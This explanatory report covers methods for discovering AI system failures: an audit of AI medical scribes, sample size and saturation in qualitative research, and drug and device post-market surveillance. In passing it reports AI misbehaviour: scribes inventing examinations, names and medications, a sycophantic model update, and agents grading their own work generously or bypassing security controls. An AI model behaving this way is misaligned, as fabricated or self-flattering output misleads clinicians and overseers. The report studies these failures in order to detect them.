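Two clinicians then judged separate samples without knowing which findings the models had accepted. They upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings in one sample and all 12 in the other, but they also upheld all 13 rejected findings in the samples. The check can't show whether the models had rejected many real failures or the clinicians tended to agree with any error they were shown.

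The failure rate depended heavily on how strict the instructions were. The strict procedure found a failure in 27.8% of a sample of 115 notes. When Fox and colleagues told Opus 5 to keep any problem a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the figure was 96.5%. The 31.3% failure rate therefore reflects one strict definition of failure.

The failure rate also depends on the choice of consultations, none of which was live. Fifty-seven came from PriMock57, a public collection of UK clinicians talking to actors playing patients, and 45 came from ACI-Bench, a collection of simulated US visits. The researchers wrote the other 40. The share of notes that failed ranged from 43.4% for PriMock57 to 13.5% for ten scenarios whose author didn't know that colleagues were planting traps in other scenarios.

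Because the researchers used existing test sets, they could give all three products the same material. But the products had no patient records, which in a clinic might have supplied a name or sex that the recording left unclear. One scribe named a patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%.

### Which errors each method found

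| Type of error | Abridge comments (390) | Hyperscribe comments (107) | Audit findings (618) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication, including allergies in the audit | 18.5% | No separate category | 18.0% |
| Patient's name or sex | Part of a group on wording and names (15.6%) | No separate category | 15.0% |
| Information attributed to the wrong person | 9.5% | 7.5% | 2.9%, all from one consultation |
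| Examinations or tests recorded as done when they weren't | No separate category | No separate category | 12.0% |
| Layout or level of detail | 8.7% | 16.8% | 7.4%, misplaced or irrelevant text only |
| Recording controls | No separate category | 20.6% | Outside the audit |

Medication was the largest category in both the Abridge comments and the audit. In one audited note, a scribe replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. The similarity of the two medication shares, 18.5% and 18.0%, is a coincidence, because a few doctors wrote most of the comments and the audit's figure includes duplicates. Still, medication ranking first in both is good evidence that scribes have a real weakness with it.

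In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts of 200 notes from live encounters with the final versions edited by doctors. Of the edited passages, 40.0% involved tests and procedures, 30.3% involved symptoms and 27.3% involved medication. The researchers didn't check whether the drafts were wrong, so some edits may reflect a doctor's preferences.

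The audit and the hospital survey differed most on errors that look like ordinary notes. In the audit, two scribes recorded physical examinations during telephone consultations, including one in which the doctor said an examination wasn't possible. Invented examination findings also came up in the survey, but they didn't form a category among the comments about individual encounters. Doctors may have rarely encountered this error, corrected it without comment, or missed it. *From authoring to editing* notes that the published evidence doesn't show whether doctors catch scribes' errors, and Fox and colleagues didn't test this either.

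Asking doctors to check their notes produces very different results from waiting for them to comment. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 doctors to assess up to 20 of their own draft notes each. The doctors assessed 356 of the pilot's 7,545 notes and had some concern about 32% of those assessed. They found omissions in 18%, close to the audit's 15.4%, and invented information in 11.5%. About 5% had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. These figures are also uncertain, because the doctors had volunteered for the pilot and most did fewer assessments than requested, but they come from live consultations and are based on a known number of checked notes.

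### Why the two percentages don't give a reporting rate

Dividing 0.93% by 31.3% gives about 3%, but this is not a measure of the share of scribe failures that doctors report. Regulators would like to know that share because doctors are known to under-report drug reactions too.

The comments concern Abridge and came from real US clinics. Fox and colleagues kept their three products anonymous, and the audited notes came from simulated and invented consultations in two countries. The definitions also differ. The 0.93% includes praise and requests about formatting, whereas the audit counted only failures that remained after a strict review. Using the lenient standard would lower the result from about 3% to about 1% without any change in the doctors' behaviour.

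A true reporting rate is the share of all failures in a set of encounters that doctors reported. To measure it, researchers would need recordings, AI drafts, signed notes and doctors' comments from one product in ordinary use. Reviewers who hadn't seen the comments would compare each draft with its recording, using a written standard. The researchers would then check whether the doctor had corrected each failure and whether they had reported it.

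A simple random sample of 1,000 encounters would include only about nine with comments, so it would be better to review every encounter with a comment and a random sample of the rest. Suppose reviewers at the hospital system confirmed a reported failure in 300 of the 467 encounters with comments, and found failures in 300 of 1,000 sampled encounters without comments. At that rate, about 14,900 of the 49,656 encounters without comments would have an unreported failure. Doctors would have reported a failure in about 2% of the encounters that had one.

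The signed notes would show whether doctors corrected the failures they didn't report. If they corrected nearly all of them, the failures meant extra work for doctors but little danger to patients. The 2% reporting rate would be alarming if the failures stayed in the signed notes. Fox and colleagues propose testing which of their verified failures doctors catch at a realistic reading speed, which would measure how well doctors check notes but not how often they report what they find.

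Researchers would also need a separate reporting rate for each type of error. Dai and colleagues eventually want an automated system to spot safety problems as comments arrive, a form of aggregated individual reporting. Suppose doctors reported 5% of wrong doses but only 0.1% of invented examinations. Ten comments about each would then mean about 200 wrong doses and 10,000 invented examinations.

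## How many users to study, and when to stop

One well-documented case can establish that a type of failure exists, so a study meant to discover failures needs participants who together have encountered as many different ones as possible, even if they don't represent all users. Before recruitment stops, the researchers also need some reason to believe that another participant would add little.

### Whom to recruit

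A convenience sample consists of whoever is easiest to reach, such as colleagues or students. It is cheap and works well for trying out interview questions, and the failures it uncovers are real. But people who are easy to reach tend to resemble one another, so if none of them mention a failure, that is only weak evidence that other users don't encounter it.

In a purposive sample, researchers choose people who meet criteria relevant to the question. *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* (Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi, 2017) used 25 interviews with HIV patients from a clinic in Atlanta. The original study was about what kept patients in treatment, so the interviewers sought out people who had stopped coming, some for much longer than others. They interviewed 16 of these people and only nine current patients, because those who had left raised a wider range of issues. A study of a chatbot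 could likewise recruit people who have stopped using it.

Maximum variation sampling is a form of purposive sampling that selects participants who differ from one another as much as possible. It is usually the best choice for discovering failures. For an AI system, researchers might recruit novices and experts, speakers of several languages, and people who use it for very different tasks. But with only one or two people of each kind, researchers cannot tell whether an unusual problem is common in that group or specific to one person.

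Theoretical sampling means choosing the next participants based on what the earlier ones said. If several people report that a chatbot abandons correct answers when they object, the researchers might look for users who argue with it constantly and users who never do. This suits a study meant to explain a failure. It is slow, because someone has to analyse each interview before arranging the next. None of these samples can be used to measure how common a failure is, which requires a random sample or something close to one.

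### Three meanings of saturation

Hennink and Kaiser note in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022) that saturation is the most common reason qualitative researchers give for their sample size, though many papers give no reason. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 as part of grounded theory, a method for building theories from data. Researchers now use the word in at least three senses, which can require very different numbers of interviews.

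Code saturation is the point at which further interviews add no new codes. In a study of chatbot failures, it would mean the list of failure types had stopped growing.

Meaning saturation is the point at which further interviews add nothing to the researcher's understanding of existing codes. A researcher might record the code "misread request" in the first interview, then learn from later ones that it happens when users leave out context or when the chatbot goes back to an earlier question. Hennink and colleagues reached code saturation after nine interviews, but meaning saturation took between 16 and 24, and some of the more abstract codes never reached it.

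Saturation originally meant theoretical saturation, the point at which new data no longer change a theory's categories or the links between them. A theory of why people accept misread answers would also need to cover the main exceptions, which researchers look for through theoretical sampling.

A paper that reports "saturation" without saying which kind could mean any of these. Code saturation is the relevant kind for listing failures, but a developer who wants to fix them will often need meaning saturation as well.

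### Where the figure of 12 interviews comes from

Many studies cite *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006) to justify a sample of about 12. Guest and colleagues analysed 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria, most of them sex workers, about how women discuss sex and how honestly they answer researchers' questions. They counted the codes in their codebook after every six interviews.

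The first six interviews from Ghana produced 80 codes, and the next six added 20. The remaining 18 from Ghana added nine, and all 30 from Nigeria added five. The first 12 interviews therefore yielded 92% of the 109 codes from Ghana and 88% of the 114 codes from both countries.

Of the 36 most common codes, 35 had appeared by the twelfth interview, compared with only 82% of the 39 rarest. Even that 82% counts only the rare codes that came up somewhere in the 60 interviews. The 82% figure is more relevant to someone looking for uncommon failures.

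Guest and colleagues warned that 12 interviews would probably be too few for a varied group or a vague subject. Their own participants were fairly similar, the topic was narrow, and everyone answered the same questions. The figure is also approximate. Hennink and colleagues point out that the team checked interviews in batches of six, so saturation could have come anywhere between the seventh interview and the twelfth.

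Later research found similar numbers. Hennink and Kaiser reviewed 23 articles, 17 of which tested saturation on real data. Apart from a few outliers, the interview studies reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, or 12 to 13 on average. Nearly all the studies concerned health, and most had a focused question and participants who were similar to one another. One outlier, which looked for themes across four countries, needed 20 to 40 interviews.

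*Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) recommends nine interviews for finding themes and 24 for meaning saturation. These numbers match the results from the 25 HIV patients, so the recommendations may add little independent support for those results.

Most of these tests are also circular, because they measure saturation as a share of the codes that the same study eventually found. A study that ends after 20 interviews will have found 100% of its codes by the twentieth, whatever it missed. In larger studies, the list of codes tends to keep growing. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) examined five studies with 30 to 70 interviews each. These studies reached 90% of their codes after 15 to 23 interviews, but new codes kept appearing almost to the end, and in one study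 the thirtieth and last interview still added to the list.

Squire and colleagues conclude that finding 90% of the codes may be a sufficient target. That is sensible for a study of what patients think of a leaflet, but riskier for a study of failures, where one of the missing codes could describe a wrong dose.

### A stopping rule, worked through

*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) offers a rule that researchers can apply during a study. They choose how many interviews form the base, how many later interviews to check at a time, and how little new information counts as saturation. The paper misstates the 2006 result as 92% of all 114 themes.

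Their invented example uses a base of four interviews, runs of two and a threshold of 5%. The first four interviews produce 17, 8, 5 and 7 new themes, which makes a base of 37 themes. The next four add 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| Interviews in the run | New themes | Share of the base | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 / 37 = 19% | Continue |
| 6 and 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 / 37 = 11% | Continue |
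| 7 and 8 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 / 37 = 3% | Stop |

The researcher would report saturation at "6+2" interviews, where the last two confirm that the interviews were yielding little new information. A stricter threshold of 0% new information would have required 10+2.

Guest and colleagues tested the rule on random sequences drawn from three real sets of interviews. With the 5% threshold, it typically stopped after 78% to 83% of the themes had appeared in the two sets with similar participants. In the third set, which combined women from Kenya and South Africa, only 62% to 71% had appeared. The same interview could be drawn twice, and a repeat adds no new themes, so the rule probably stopped somewhat earlier than it would in practice. Even so, a study that reaches "saturation" by this rule can miss a large share of the themes.

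The rule is valuable because readers can see exactly what the researchers did, but it is more permissive than it looks. In the example, a run can contain one new theme and still pass, so the rule would be satisfied even if every second interview kept producing a new theme. It also counts all themes equally, though few people would want to stop interviewing if the one new theme in interview 7 were "the agent deleted my files".

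### Objections to saturation

In *To saturate or not to saturate?* (2021), Braun and Clarke argue that stopping when no new themes appear makes sense only if the themes are already in the data. They reject this standard for their own method, as they also reject agreement between coders. Researchers using the method keep splitting, merging and renaming codes as they go, so a new reading is always possible, and they have to judge when the analysis is good enough for its purpose.

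Braun and Clarke also suspect that saturation often results from how researchers choose their themes. If the themes come from the interview questions, every theme will appear almost at once, and later interviews can only add examples. They also document how the number 12 has become a ritual. One study of videos checked for saturation at the eighth and twelfth video on the grounds that 12 was the accepted minimum. Another paper wrongly cited Braun and Clarke as recommending at least 12 interviews.

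Their criticism of the ritual is convincing. How far the deeper objection applies depends on what a study is for. It applies fully to a study of what losing an AI companion means to people, but much less to a list of the ways a coding agent goes wrong. Whether an agent has ever bypassed a security control is a question about events, even if the researchers coding the data have to agree on what counts as a bypass.

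As an alternative, Braun and Clarke point to information power, which Malterud, Siersma and Guassora proposed in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (2016). The more relevant information the participants hold, the fewer of them a study needs. The number needed depends on how narrow the aim is, how closely the participants fit it, whether there is an established theory to build on, how good the conversations are, and whether the analysis examines a few cases closely or compares many.

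By the standard of information power, ten blind people who use an image-description app every day and can show an interviewer their saved photos might be plenty for a study of misread labels. Ten members of the public would be too few for a study of "problems with AI". Information power is a good way to plan a study, but it doesn't give a specific sample size or show what a finished study is likely to have missed.

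### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

Simple probability can help with that. Suppose a share *p* of users have experienced a failure and would mention it in an interview. The chance that one randomly chosen user doesn't mention it is 1 − *p*. If users are independent of one another, the chance that none of *n* users mentions it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

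chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure affects 5% of users, 12 interviews have a 46% chance of finding it (1 − 0.95^12). The number of interviews needed for a 95% chance is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, where *p* is the proportion of users affected. This formula comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *n*, the number of interviews.

| Share of users who have the failure and would mention it | Chance of discovery in 12 interviews | Interviews for a 95% chance |
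|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 93% | 14 |
| 10% | 72% | 29 |
| 5% | 46% | 59 |
| 1.25% | 14% | 239 |
| 1% | 11% | 299 |

The 1.25% row represents a failure that affects 5% of users but that only a quarter of those affected notice and mention. That quarter is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because only about a fifth of the failures that Potts and Sudhof counted in ChatGPT logs showed any visible sign of trouble. With this assumption, the required number of interviews rises from 59 to 239. If nobody notices the failure, as with the tenant whose letter lacked a date, interviews won't reveal it unless someone also checks the output.

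The table shows why 12 interviews can be enough for common themes but far too few for rare failures. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of student placements in Australian aged-care homes, the number of new codes from residents' relatives fell from 22 in the first interview to none by the fifth. Despite this apparent saturation, five interviews have a 33% chance of missing an experience that one relative in five has had.

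Hennink and Kaiser object to such formulas because they assume a random sample and a known prevalence, which qualitative researchers rarely have. They worry about a "misleading veil of scientific authenticity". Their objection is a good reason not to use the formula to declare that a study needs exactly 59 people. But researchers who don't know the true value of *p* can still try several possible values to see what kinds of failure their study would probably miss.

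The calculation still applies to purposive sampling, which is meant to raise *p*. Suppose a failure affects 5% of all users but 30% of those who dictate their messages. Twelve interviews with people who dictate would have a 99% chance of revealing it. Recruiting 12 people from one office could have the opposite effect, because they share the same software and habits, so the twelfth interview would largely repeat the first.

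The same reasoning applies when a study finds nothing. If none of *n* randomly chosen users mentions a given kind of failure, the true share who would mention it is probably below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. It works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If none of 300 users mentions a failure, the limit is 1%. For 12 users, the rule gives 25%, slightly above the exact limit of 22%. A failure that one user in five would report could therefore go unmentioned in 12 interviews.

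Another common stopping rule looks weak in this light. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a proposal by Francis and colleagues to analyse an initial set of interviews, say ten, and then stop once three more in a row yield nothing new. But if each further interview had a 60% chance of yielding something new, three in a row would still yield nothing new about 6% of the time.

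### Why five users are not enough

Designers of ordinary software have a more optimistic rule of testing with five users. It dates from 1993, when Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer fitted a mathematical model to results from several usability projects. According to Guest and colleagues' 2006 summary, about five participants gave the best return on the money spent. Nielsen later popularised the rule using an average detection rate of 31%, meaning a typical user runs into 31% of an interface's problems. At that rate, five users would find 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%, of them.

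A formula based on the average share of users each problem affects will be too optimistic whenever some problems affect more people than others. Suppose half of a product's problems affect 60% of users each, and the other half affect 2% each. The average is still 31%. Five users would find 99% of the common problems but only 10% of the rare ones, or 54% overall. With 15 users, the formula predicts that almost all the problems will be found, but the true figure is 63%, because nearly three-quarters of the rare ones are still undiscovered.

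The five-user rule works best when everyone performs the same few tasks on the same screens, and when the team plans to fix what it finds and test again. Chatbot users bring different tasks, and two people who type the same request may get different answers, so chatbots are likely to have many rare failures. Testing with five users is still worthwhile because it will probably find the most common problems in an afternoon, but it can't show that only minor ones are left.

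### Estimating what remains unseen

Every calculation so far requires a guess about *p*. Two methods avoid guessing by using the rare findings in the data already collected. If many types of failure have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all.

The first method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is:

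number of types seen exactly once / total number of observations

The second, Chao1, is named after the statistician Anne Chao, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species live in an area. It estimates how many types remain unseen:

(types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice)

In this invented dataset, users of a chatbot have described 120 failures, which the researchers have sorted into 18 types.

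| How often a type appeared | Types | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 6 | 6 |
| Twice | 2 | 4 |
| Three times or more | 10 | 110 |
| Total | 18 | 120 |

The Good-Turing share is 6/120, so there is about a 5% chance that the next report will describe a new type. Chao1 gives 6² / (2 × 2) = 9 unseen types, for a total of 27. The types found so far cover about 95% of the reports users would make, but perhaps only two-thirds of all types, because the nine missing ones are rare. That is enough for a team deciding which common complaint to fix first, but not for one worried about rare disasters.

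Chao1 is best read as a minimum, because any number of failure types could be too rare to appear in 120 reports. It is also very sensitive to coding. If a second coder decided that two of the types seen once were the same failure, four types would have been seen once and three twice, and the estimate would fall from nine unseen types to fewer than three. Researchers should therefore settle their codebook before calculating the estimate, and try the calculation with the doubtful cases coded both ways.

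Both methods treat the reports as independent random draws. If one person describes the same failure 40 times, the collection will look more complete than it is. It is therefore safer to count each failure type once per person and use the versions of these formulas designed for such counts.

Squire and colleagues' results show the same warning sign in real interviews. Of the codes that first appeared after a study had reached 90%, 44% to 64% occurred in only one interview. With so many seen only once, a longer study would very likely have found more codes.

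### What saturation covers in studies of AI

Mittal and colleagues stopped adding to MANDATE, their list of 23 types of agent failure, when a larger sample of Reddit posts yielded no new type. Their samples held 1,635, 8,175 and 16,350 posts. If the largest sample contained no new type, then by the rule of three a missing type could appear in at most about one post in 5,450, or 30 posts in the whole collection, which is far stronger evidence that the list is complete than any interview study could provide.

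This assumes that the language model doing the search would have detected a new type. If it missed half of such cases, the limit would be about 60 posts. The rarest type on the list, an agent grading its own work too generously, has 33 reported cases, so a missing type could be about as common as some that are included.

The more important gaps come from what the search left out. It covered only what users of mostly technical forums noticed and chose to post, and it excluded tasks that were beyond an agent's abilities. Reading the other 90% of the posts would not fill these gaps, but interviewing office workers or checking agents' logs might.

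Good-Turing can't be used on MANDATE's final counts because the classifier that produced them had to choose from the 23 existing types. A new kind of failure could only get an old label or none. Since every type has at least 33 cases, the formula would estimate that nothing remains unseen, but the procedure guaranteed that result. Good-Turing needs counts from coding that still allows new categories.

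An "other" category is of limited help in finding new kinds of failure. Potts and Sudhof concluded that they had few blind spots because only ten conversations fell into theirs. But some of their named categories are very broad. Almost any conversation that ends early without an obvious result can count as a "walkaway", so a new kind of failure could easily go unnoticed there. Before settling on their categories, each of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 100 conversations by hand. A failure that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 63% chance of appearing in a sample that size.

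### How product teams use the same rule

People who build AI products have adopted saturation for error analysis, in which someone reads transcripts of real conversations, notes what went wrong in each, and sorts the notes into categories. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a popular course on evaluating AI products, advise teams to read around 100 transcripts and continue until they stop finding new kinds of failure.

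This is good advice for a team that would otherwise read no transcripts, and the common failures the team finds this way are usually the ones to fix first. How much the team can conclude depends on how many transcripts in a row showed nothing new before it stopped. If it stops after 20, then by the rule of three, up to 15% of the rest could still contain something new. After 100, the limit is 3%. For a product with 100,000 conversations a day, that could still be 3,000 a day with a failure nobody on the team has seen.

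Teams can also find failures efficiently through purposive sampling, which here means choosing transcripts that are likely to contain them, such as those with complaints or repeated requests. They should keep a separate random sample, because the failure rate in the chosen transcripts can't be used to estimate the overall rate, and because users often don't complain.

### Why saturation expires

All these methods assume that the thing under study stays the same. Guest and colleagues wrote in 2006 that saturation becomes "a moving target" if the interview questions keep changing. AI systems can change even when the questions stay the same. OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, so a researcher who had completed a full list of the model's failures two days earlier would have needed to start looking again.

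New uses can also lead to new failures, even if the model hasn't changed. Researchers may stop finding new failures in a chatbot that people use for recipes, then find more when people start asking it about medication.

When Potts and Sudhof gave old prompts to newer models, the remaining failures fell into much the same categories. The test was limited because it used only single messages and the researchers' existing categories, but it suggests that a codebook built from one model can still be useful for later ones. Researchers still have to measure the frequencies again and recheck any claim that the list of failures is complete.

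Researchers can therefore keep the codebook after an update, but they should restart the count of interviews or transcripts. If an update introduces a failure that affects 5% of users, 300 interviews about the previous version cannot reveal it, and 12 interviews about the new version have at best a 46% chance of revealing it.

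## How medicine monitors products after approval

A study cannot detect failures that appear after it ends, so monitoring has to continue. Medicine has organised this work since the 1960s. It is called post-market surveillance, and it tracks drugs, vaccines and devices after approval, while doctors and patients are using them.

### What approval trials miss

Companies typically test a new drug on a few thousand people before approval. If none of 3,000 participants has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect up to one user in 1,000, by the rule of three. A harm that takes two years to develop also won't appear in a six-month trial.

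Trials include few or no people from some groups. Researchers often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses. Pfizer's trial of its COVID-19 vaccine in 12- to 15-year-olds gave the vaccine to 1,131 children, about half of them boys. The vaccine can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and US authorities later received about 63 reports of it for every million second doses given to boys aged 12 to 17. At that rate, the trial had less than a 4% chance of including even one case.

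More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved in the US over the past decade later had serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high-risk medical* (2026). The recalled devices shared no consistent features, so regulators could not easily have identified them before approval.

### From a report to a signal

The process usually starts with a spontaneous report, an account of suspected harm that someone sends in voluntarily, outside any study. Countries set up reporting systems after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The Netherlands, the UK and Denmark were the first, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. A doctor, pharmacist or patient can send a report without proof that the product caused the harm. They name the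 product, describe what happened and when, and give details such as the patient's age and other medicines.

Staff then code the report into standard terms. For drugs they use MedDRA, an international dictionary with tens of thousands of terms, in which "his eyes went yellow" might become "jaundice". Standard terms let staff count similar reports, but very fine categories can hide a pattern. If ten reports of the same liver injury are coded under five different terms, the count for each term may not look unusual. Device regulators share a similar codebook with 27 main categories of device problem.

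Next, analysts look for a signal, a pattern in reports that justifies investigation but does not prove a cause. One simple method is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares a reaction's share of one drug's reports with its share of the reports for all other drugs. In this invented example, the reaction is liver injury:

| | Liver injury | Any other reaction | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
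| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 49,500 | 50,000 |

ratio = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)) = (20 / 400) / (500 / 50,000) = 0.05 / 0.01 = 5

Liver injury's share of reports is therefore five times as large for drug X as for other drugs. A common rule, which Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, requires this ratio to be at least 2, with at least three reports and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Drug X easily meets these criteria, with a chi-squared of about 60.

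But this table doesn't show how often drug X injures the liver, because it lacks a denominator, the number of people who took the drug. The 20 reports could come from 2,000 users or two million.

The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to the liver. If a news story prompts another 1,600 people to report that drug X made them sick, liver injury becomes 20 of 2,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio falls to 1. The signal disappears, although the drug is just as dangerous as before. Low reporting distorts the ratio less if it is even across drugs and reactions. If doctors reported one in twenty of every reaction to every drug, the ratio would stay at about 5.

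### From a signal to a decision

Reviewers then assess whether the product caused the harm. They check whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, stopped when they stopped taking it, and came back if they started again. They also consider other explanations, such as another illness, and whether a biological mechanism is plausible. Single cases often remain unclear because some harms, such as a heart attack, can't be reversed by stopping the drug. Regulators may then compare people who take the drug with similar people who don't, or require the company to run a study.

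If the evidence is strong enough, regulators can take formal action. The mildest is to change the label, the official information about a product's uses and risks. They can also warn the public directly. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned of a rare eye condition caused by GLP-1 products, a group that includes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, according to RAPS's *This Week*. A stronger step is to restrict who gets the product. Finland stopped giving Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine to men under 30 in October 2021 because of myocarditis. Regulators withdraw a drug only as a last resort, since one that harms a few people may help many more.

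### Who has to report, and to whom

| | Drugs | Vaccines | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | FAERS | VAERS | MAUDE |
| UK | Yellow Card | Yellow Card | Yellow Card |
| EU | EudraVigilance | EudraVigilance | National authorities |

The FDA runs the US systems, including VAERS, which it manages jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). These systems received about six million reports a year, according to ReachMD. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which also displays VAERS data, and planned to add the device reports in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that companies' reporting duties stayed the same.

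Patients and most doctors can choose whether to report problems with a product, but manufacturers are required to. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the US rules for devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if the danger to the public requires urgent action.

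The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, also requires manufacturers to look for problems. Each manufacturer needs a surveillance plan and must collect data for as long as its device is in use, then use the data to update its risk assessment and instructions. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices must also write regular safety reports, at least once a year for the two highest classes. All manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, deaths within 10 days and serious threats to public health within two days. A manufacturer that corrects a fault in devices already in use must send users a field safety notice.

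Under the regulation, manufacturers must also report any significant increase in the frequency or severity of minor incidents, a trend that no single report would reveal. To do this properly, they need to know how many devices are in use, which spontaneous reports don't show. Great Britain introduced similar surveillance rules in June 2025.

Such duties depend on enforcement. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports on a study that found the FDA had let some companies submit incomplete, inaccurate and late information. The researchers estimated that at least 12,000 adverse events went uncounted as a result.

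### Searching health records

Spontaneous reporting is passive, because the regulator waits for someone to suspect a problem. In active surveillance, researchers search health records for harm whether or not anyone suspected it. The FDA's Sentinel system searches data from insurers and health systems, which keep their own records, run a program the FDA sends them, and return mostly summary results. The records also include people who took the drug without harm, so the FDA can calculate the rate of harm.

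After approving the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, the FDA received many more reports of serious bleeding for it than for warfarin, the older alternative. But doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding and had little reason to report it. When the FDA checked insurance records, it found that new users of dabigatran had lower bleeding rates than new users of warfarin.

That analysis did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of about 134,000 older patients adjusted for them and found 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and bowel with dabigatran, but about two-thirds less bleeding inside the skull. So the reports reflected a real risk, but they gave a misleading picture of which drug was safer.

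Active surveillance works best for harms that leave a clear record, such as a hospital admission. A patient who feels listless and stops taking the tablets may never appear in the data as harmed. Researchers also usually have to decide in advance which harm to look for. Spontaneous reports are therefore more useful for discovering harms, and health records are more useful for measuring how common they are.

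### How much goes unreported

In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that measured what share of drug reactions detected by other means never reached a reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

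A regulator can't correct for underreporting simply by scaling up the number of reports, because the result depends heavily on the share of cases that go unreported. Thirty reports would mean 500 cases if 94% went unreported, about 170 if 82% did, and 1,500 if 98% did.

Even very serious reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. Australian hospital studies in the same review found much higher reporting rates, 71.6% among 81 patients with severe skin reactions and 47.5% among 80 with anaphylaxis. The samples are small, but they show that the 94% figure does not apply everywhere.

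In a 2022 survey, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on How to Improve Reporting*, 38% of 132 health professionals admitted that they had not always reported reactions they suspected. This figure can't be compared with the 94%, because it is a share of people rather than reactions and leaves out reactions that nobody recognised. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) measured under-reporting more directly, by comparing spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that active surveillance found per 10,000 doses used.

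Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports about a drug. In 2007, the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid drug, changed the tablets' inactive ingredients. New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years. Over the next 18 months, amid heavy media coverage, it received about 1,400. Tests found that the new tablets contained the right amount of the active ingredient. Some patients may have reacted to the change, but the coverage must explain much of such a large increase.

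### How regulators found the myocarditis risk

Detecting myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination was one of the system's successes. In spring 2021, doctors in Israel and the US military noticed cases in young men, usually within days of the second dose of an mRNA vaccine. By 11 June, VAERS had received 1,226 reports after about 296 million doses. That rate, about four per million doses, doesn't look alarming on its own.

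The CDC then divided the reports by age, sex and dose:

| Group | Reports per million second doses |
|---|---|
| Males aged 12 to 29 | 40.6 |
| Males aged 30 and over | 2.4 |
| Females aged 12 to 29 | 4.2 |
| Females aged 30 and over | 1.0 |

It also compared the reports with the number of cases expected without vaccination. For boys aged 12 to 17, it expected at most four in the week after the second dose, but VAERS had 128. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses VAERS as an example of a system in which reports above a baseline lead to further investigation.

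Because the US had counted the doses, the CDC could calculate reporting rates, which is rarely possible from spontaneous reports alone. Extra reports from worried doctors could have raised these rates, so the CDC also reviewed medical details to confirm cases. As another check, Klein and colleagues (2021) used active surveillance, searching the records of several large US health systems. They found no clear excess when all ages were combined. But among people aged 12 to 39, the rate was about ten times as high in the week after vaccination as three to six weeks after, a difference of 6.3 cases per million doses.

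The FDA added a warning about myocarditis on 25 June 2021, about six weeks after it authorised Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds. This side effect was unusually easy to detect because myocarditis is rare in teenagers, it appeared within days of vaccination, and doctors around the world were watching for side effects.

### Why Vioxx stayed on sale for five years

Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in May 1999, had none of these advantages. It increased the risk of heart attack. But many of its users were older people with arthritis, who often have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack had little reason to blame the painkiller.

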